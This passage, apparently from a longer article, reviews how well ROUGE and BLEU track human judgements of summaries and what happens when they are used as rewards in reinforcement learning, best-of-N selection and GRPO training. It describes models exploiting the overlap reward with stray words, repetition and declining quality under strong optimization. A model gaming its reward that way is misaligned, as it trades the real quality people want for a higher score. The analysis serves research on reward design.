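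In *Neural Text Summarization*, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and the workers' scores was between 0.06 and 0.08 for all four qualities. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the systems, was about 0.3 overall and 0.42 to 0.49 for the three extractive systems. These τ values look like averages of separate rankings for each article, because a single ranking of three systems without ties can only give a τ of ±1 or ±0.33. Surprisingly, increasing the number of references to ten lowered the Pearson correlations for ROUGE-1 to between 0.03 and 0.05.

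These numbers aren't strictly comparable. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of text metrics, points out that such studies differ in their tasks, their correlation measures and the quality of their human judgements. All three studies used crowd workers, and in SummEval crowd workers' scores had almost no relation to experts' scores. If only a quarter of the variation in a set of ratings reflects real differences between summaries, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of 0.5 with them. Some of the weakness in these correlations therefore comes from the ratings rather than from ROUGE.

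### Why a usable metric can be a poor reward

Böhm and colleagues argue that ROUGE is a misleading reward for reinforcement learning because training depends on scores for single summaries, where ROUGE is least reliable. Self-critical training, for example, compares two summaries of one article. Suppose one system's true average lead is one ROUGE point, but its lead varies between articles with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single article, it scores higher only 54% of the time. Averaged over the 11,490 test articles, the lead has a standard error of 0.09 points, so the better system almost always scores higher.

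This is only part of the explanation, since random errors in the reward mostly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of training comparisons, unlike consistent errors such as credit for a stray "and".

A correlation measured on existing systems can easily miss such an error. Nothing in particular about maximum likelihood training should make systems differ in how many stray words they add. They differ in how well they find the important content and phrase it, which affects both ROUGE and the ratings, so the two rise together. Training on ROUGE creates other differences, including in the number of stray words.

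In the two experiments that rated a ROUGE-only network, or what looks like one, systems with higher ROUGE-1 scores tended to be rated less readable. Scialom and colleagues trained four networks that differed mainly in how much ROUGE counted in their training. Their ranking by ROUGE-1 was the exact reverse of their ranking by readability (τ = −1), and for relevance τ was zero. For the three Salesforce networks of 2017, τ between ROUGE-1 and readability was −0.33. Three or four systems are very few, but both readability values are far below the 0.52 for fluency in the expert data. Across individual Salesforce summaries, the correlation was weakly positive, even though it was negative across the three networks.

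Böhm and colleagues also write that an evaluation metric should rank summaries of every quality, while a reward mainly needs to separate the best from the mediocre and the bad. ROUGE does this poorly. In their data, summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings.

### ROUGE and newer summarizers

*References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarization and found that 79% still used ROUGE. It also compared metrics with human ratings of summaries written by four large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, for 48 documents in 12 genres. For individual summaries, the correlations were weak or absent. They were generally lower than for the older systems in SummEval, and adding references no longer improved them. The raters typically scored the models' summaries higher than the human-written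 references, so similarity to a reference was a doubtful sign of quality.

*References Matter* also measures how much ROUGE scores depend on the choice of reference. For the articles in SummEval, it scores each human-written summary against the others. The ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries for a given article differed by about 35 points on average, while the scores of all the machine summaries differed by less than 20. Changing the reference often changed the ranking of the systems. The same instability would affect a ROUGE reward on CNN/Daily Mail, because self-critical training might discourage a summary that it now reinforces if it used a different but equally valid reference.

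ROUGE works better on some kinds of text than others. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) finds weak or negative correlations with human judgement on most of its datasets, but a substantial one for ROUGE-1 on patents, where exact terminology matters. ROUGE's replacements are not always better. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition in writing meeting minutes, gives a correlation of 0.3 between ROUGE-1 and human scores. The GPT-based judge that the organizers had planned to use as the official measure had correlations of 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13 for relevance.

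## ROUGE as a training target for pretrained language models

The summarizers of 2017 learned to write almost entirely from the reference summaries in their training data, so a bad reward could easily undo what they had learned. Later summarizers start from language models already trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If ROUGE made summaries unreadable only because the early networks were weak, training on it should do little harm to a pretrained model. Experiments since 2020 suggest that pretrained models avoid the worst damage, but that ROUGE is still a poor guide to better summaries.

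### Picking the best of N summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested ROUGE without reinforcement learning. They used maximum likelihood to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written. The model then generated N summaries of a post, a program kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward learned from human preferences, and people judged the results. The researchers tried values of N up to 2048.

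This best-of-N method tests the metric separately from the training algorithm. The model's weights don't change, so noisy gradients and misplaced credit for stray words can't affect the result. Only the ranking of the summaries matters, so there is no weight like γ to set. The method also limits how strange the output can get. The program chooses only from the N draws, so a text that the model writes with probability p has at most an N · p chance of being chosen. If one summary in 100,000 has a broken ending, at most about 2% of the chosen summaries have one, even at N = 2048.

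Selection still moves the output away from the model's ordinary writing, and the KL divergence measures how far. Let u be the share of the model's summaries that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary summary, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, the density of u is N · u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen summaries. The average of ln u is −1/N, so

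KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

if no two summaries tie. This gives 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 8, 3.2 at N = 64 and 6.6 at N = 2048. The 1.3-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on their final learned reward reached 18. For learned rewards, they found that selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning moved the model further. Selection is therefore a reasonable stand-in for training, at least with those rewards.

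When ROUGE was used to choose among candidates, summary quality peaked at a smaller N than with any of the three learned rewards, and at a substantially lower level. Beyond the peak, choosing from more candidates made the summaries worse, and quality fell much faster than under the learned rewards. ROUGE did worse even though it was computed using the human-written summary of the same post, a large advantage over the learned rewards, which used only the post and the candidate.

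The decline suggests that the summaries with the very highest ROUGE scores had something systematically wrong with them. Random error in ROUGE doesn't fully explain it, because if ROUGE were quality plus normally distributed noise, a larger N would bring smaller and smaller gains, but no losses. Weak references don't easily explain it either. People did prefer the final 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their preferences to the Reddit authors' own summaries in 61% of comparisons, but a model ten times larger, trained by maximum likelihood, won only 43% of its comparisons with those summaries. Getting closer to the references in substance should therefore have helped the small model.

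Optimizing too hard for a learned reward can also make summaries worse. When Stiennon and colleagues trained against an earlier version of their reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. In the selection test, quality began to decline earlier with ROUGE than with the learned reward, and it had improved less by then.

### ROUGE and better summaries

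Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each score was higher for the summary that a human rater chose from a pair. Both summaries came from the same model, as do the samples compared in reinforcement learning.

| Source of the pairs | ROUGE | Longer summary | Learned reward | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion model, ML | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion model, ML | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
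| Reddit, 6.7-billion model, trained on preferences | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, 6.7-billion model, ML | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

ROUGE agreed with raters 57.7% of the time, which is enough for light selection to help, such as keeping the higher-scoring of two summaries. But on summaries from the model trained on human preferences, ROUGE did no better than chance. Raters also agreed less with each other on those pairs, so they were harder to judge, yet the learned reward still matched the raters' choices 62.3% of the time. On CNN/Daily Mail, choosing the longer summary predicted people's choices better than ROUGE did.

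A stronger model therefore doesn't make ROUGE a better reward. It writes fewer obviously bad summaries, which are probably the ones ROUGE is best at detecting. On the Reddit posts, people clearly preferred the summaries from the preference-trained models, although these scored slightly lower on ROUGE than those from the supervised models.

### GRPO with a ROUGE-L reward

In 2025, several groups used overlap rewards again, with a newer algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt. Training makes responses with above-average rewards for the group more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable, weighting each response by its difference from the average divided by the group's standard deviation. A limit on the size of each update and, usually, a KL penalty keep the model from changing too quickly or too far.

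In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, that had already learned to follow instructions. They compared four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a large general-purpose reward model, and their own PrefBERT, a small model that compares a response with the reference and predicts a quality rating. The prompts asked for explanations, short essays and similar texts, and the reference answers came partly from Reddit users and partly from another language model.

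GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated responses to 150 prompts, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | GPT-4 | People, overall | People, mean of datasets | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 4.69% |
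| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 8.59% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 | 4.55% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 4.34% |
| Large reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 4.18% |
| ML | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 8.29% |

The two columns of human ratings differ because the published overall averages are inconsistent with the results for the separate datasets. PrefBERT's published overall rating is 3.36, but no average of its ratings on the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5) could be that low. The second column is the plain average of the ratings on the three datasets.

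This discrepancy changes how the ROUGE-L model compares with the other two. In the published overall ratings, it is slightly better than the starting model and 0.05 points behind PrefBERT. In the dataset averages, it is slightly worse than the starting model and 0.35 points behind PrefBERT. If each response had one rating and the standard deviation was 1, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.12. The 0.35-point gap would then be clear, but the difference between the ROUGE-L model and the starting model would be too small to interpret in either column.

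Even so, these results show nothing like the collapse in readability that Scialom and colleagues reported in 2019. Repetition did rise with the ROUGE-L reward, from 4.69% to 8.59% of word pairs. The 2019 study that attributed repetition to ROUGE lacked this before-and-after comparison. But maximum-likelihood training on the same references gave almost the same rate, 8.29%, so the increase may come from imitating these references.

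The raters also found the ROUGE-L model's answers generic. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, it defined each one instead. Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, because the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training. But that is five points on the usual scale, more than the 3.59 points Paulus and colleagues gained on ROUGE-L in 2017. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so rewards of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 produce the same updates as rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the differences within a group mostly reflect chance overlap, training amplifies it, so the signal may have been misleading rather than weak.

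### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, report much better results with BLEU, although Yapei Chang worked on both this paper and the PrefBERT paper. BLEU measures what share of a response's one- to four-word sequences match the reference, and it penalizes responses shorter than the reference. Chang and colleagues used GRPO to train three models on 5,000 prompts, chosen because the starting model's responses to them had especially low BLEU scores. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged the trained models' responses to four sets of test prompts.

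| Average score | Start | ML, one pass | ML, equal steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with the BLEU reward improved all three models and worked nearly as well as training with a reward model based on human preferences. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's score by only one point, so most of the improvement must come from BLEU. BLEU training also led to less repetition than one pass of maximum-likelihood training (15.5% against 20.1% for the larger Qwen model). On two of three question sets, it produced a higher automatic fact-checking score than either reward-model or maximum-likelihood training. On the third, its score was about the same as the reward model's.

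GRPO ran for 1,250 steps, far more than one pass of maximum-likelihood training, which made the BLEU reward look better by comparison. When Chang and colleagues gave maximum likelihood the same number of steps, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. A pretrained model can evidently improve either by being rewarded for overlap with good references or by being trained to predict them.

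Two co-authors who had not helped set up the comparison judged 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model, each pairing a response from the BLEU version with one from the reward-model version. The first judge rated the BLEU response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model response in the other 47.5%. The results suggest that the two rewards work about equally well, but the judges did not see responses from the starting model or from maximum-likelihood training.

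Chang and colleagues also checked BLEU against people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. BLEU with five references matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model used in training and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU. These rates are far above the 50% to 58% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE in 2020, but the tasks differ. The Chatbot Arena pairs are also easier, because the answers come from different models that can differ widely in quality and the researchers had removed ties. GRPO has to rank several responses from one model, which is closer to the comparison in the 2020 study.

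With five references per prompt, training the larger Qwen model on the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L raised its average score from 34.3 to 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone. This is the most favourable result here for a reward that includes ROUGE, though the task was general instruction following and a language model judged the outputs.

### Summarization with a ROUGE reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used ROUGE to train a summarizer again. Their model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, summarized groups of news articles on the same story. The main reward was the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. A second reward discouraged summaries of the wrong length:

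length reward = exp(−|target length − summary length| / target length)

A summary twice the target length gets 0.37, and one five times the target length gets 0.02. The researchers had seen summaries that long in early trials. This reward penalizes padding much more heavily than F1 does.

| Multi-News dataset | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.22 | 7.28 | 15.03 |
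| ML | 43.24 | 14.28 | 20.51 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.43 | 12.70 | 19.19 |
| ROUGE and topic reward | 43.51 | 14.31 | 21.55 |

Training on the ROUGE reward raised all three scores a lot, but maximum likelihood raised them more. The reward had produced higher scores than maximum likelihood in 2017, but the Salesforce network had first been trained by maximum likelihood on the same task. This model was trained on general instructions and then directly on the reward. It could learn only from its own summaries, which may rarely have resembled the references.

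The best model was trained with an added reward for covering the same topics as the articles. GPT-4.1 chose its summaries over those of the maximum-likelihood model in 78 of 100 comparisons, and in 71 when the two summaries were shown in reverse order. The test did not include the model trained without the topic reward, and people did not rate the quality of any of the summaries. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries from their reinforcement-learning models to check for excessive repetition of topic words, and found none.

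ROUGE can also rise when it isn't the reward. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that needs no references and favours responses that agree with the model's other responses to the same prompt. On XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, this method raised a Llama model's score from 36.1 to 41.9 on a version of ROUGE-L that splits summaries into sentences, but a Mistral model's only from 23.0 to 24.3. The paper also notes that some training with references raised the metric it optimized but not ROUGE-L.

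### Conditions that changed after 2017

Chang and colleagues credit their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their most direct evidence is for references. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, they trained the larger Qwen model with different references and kept the other settings the same. The average score was 45.3 with the dataset's own references, a mix of human and machine writing, 42.4 with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 34.6 with answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was barely above the starting model. The Gemini answers averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so BLEU's penalty for short responses may have pushed it to fill the available space regardless of the question. References for this purpose evidently need to be both well written and a suitable length. The CNN/Daily Mail highlights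 were short enough, but experts had rated them below the opening sentences of the articles.

Some evidence suggests that a stronger starting model helps. In the PrefBERT experiment, training on ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's rating by 0.59 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.22 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes during training, and a pretrained model seldom writes a fragment like "Lewis Hamilton has." In the main *BLEUBERI* experiment, each model wrote eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, or 40,000 in all. If one response in 100,000 contained such a fragment, a model would have only about a one-in-three chance of writing even one during training.

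The effect of the KL penalty is harder to assess. Li, Chang and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues both included one, but neither group reports a ROUGE run without it. Chang and colleagues don't list one among their main training settings. The Salesforce network trained on ROUGE alone had neither this penalty nor a maximum-likelihood loss to constrain it.

The amount of training may matter just as much. *BLEUBERI* used 40,000 responses, far fewer than the 287,113 articles in one pass through the Salesforce training data. In the best-of-N test, selecting on ROUGE improved the summaries at first but made them worse as the selection got stronger. Chang and colleagues did not fully explore longer training, so their BLEU reward may have worked partly because they stopped before any decline began.
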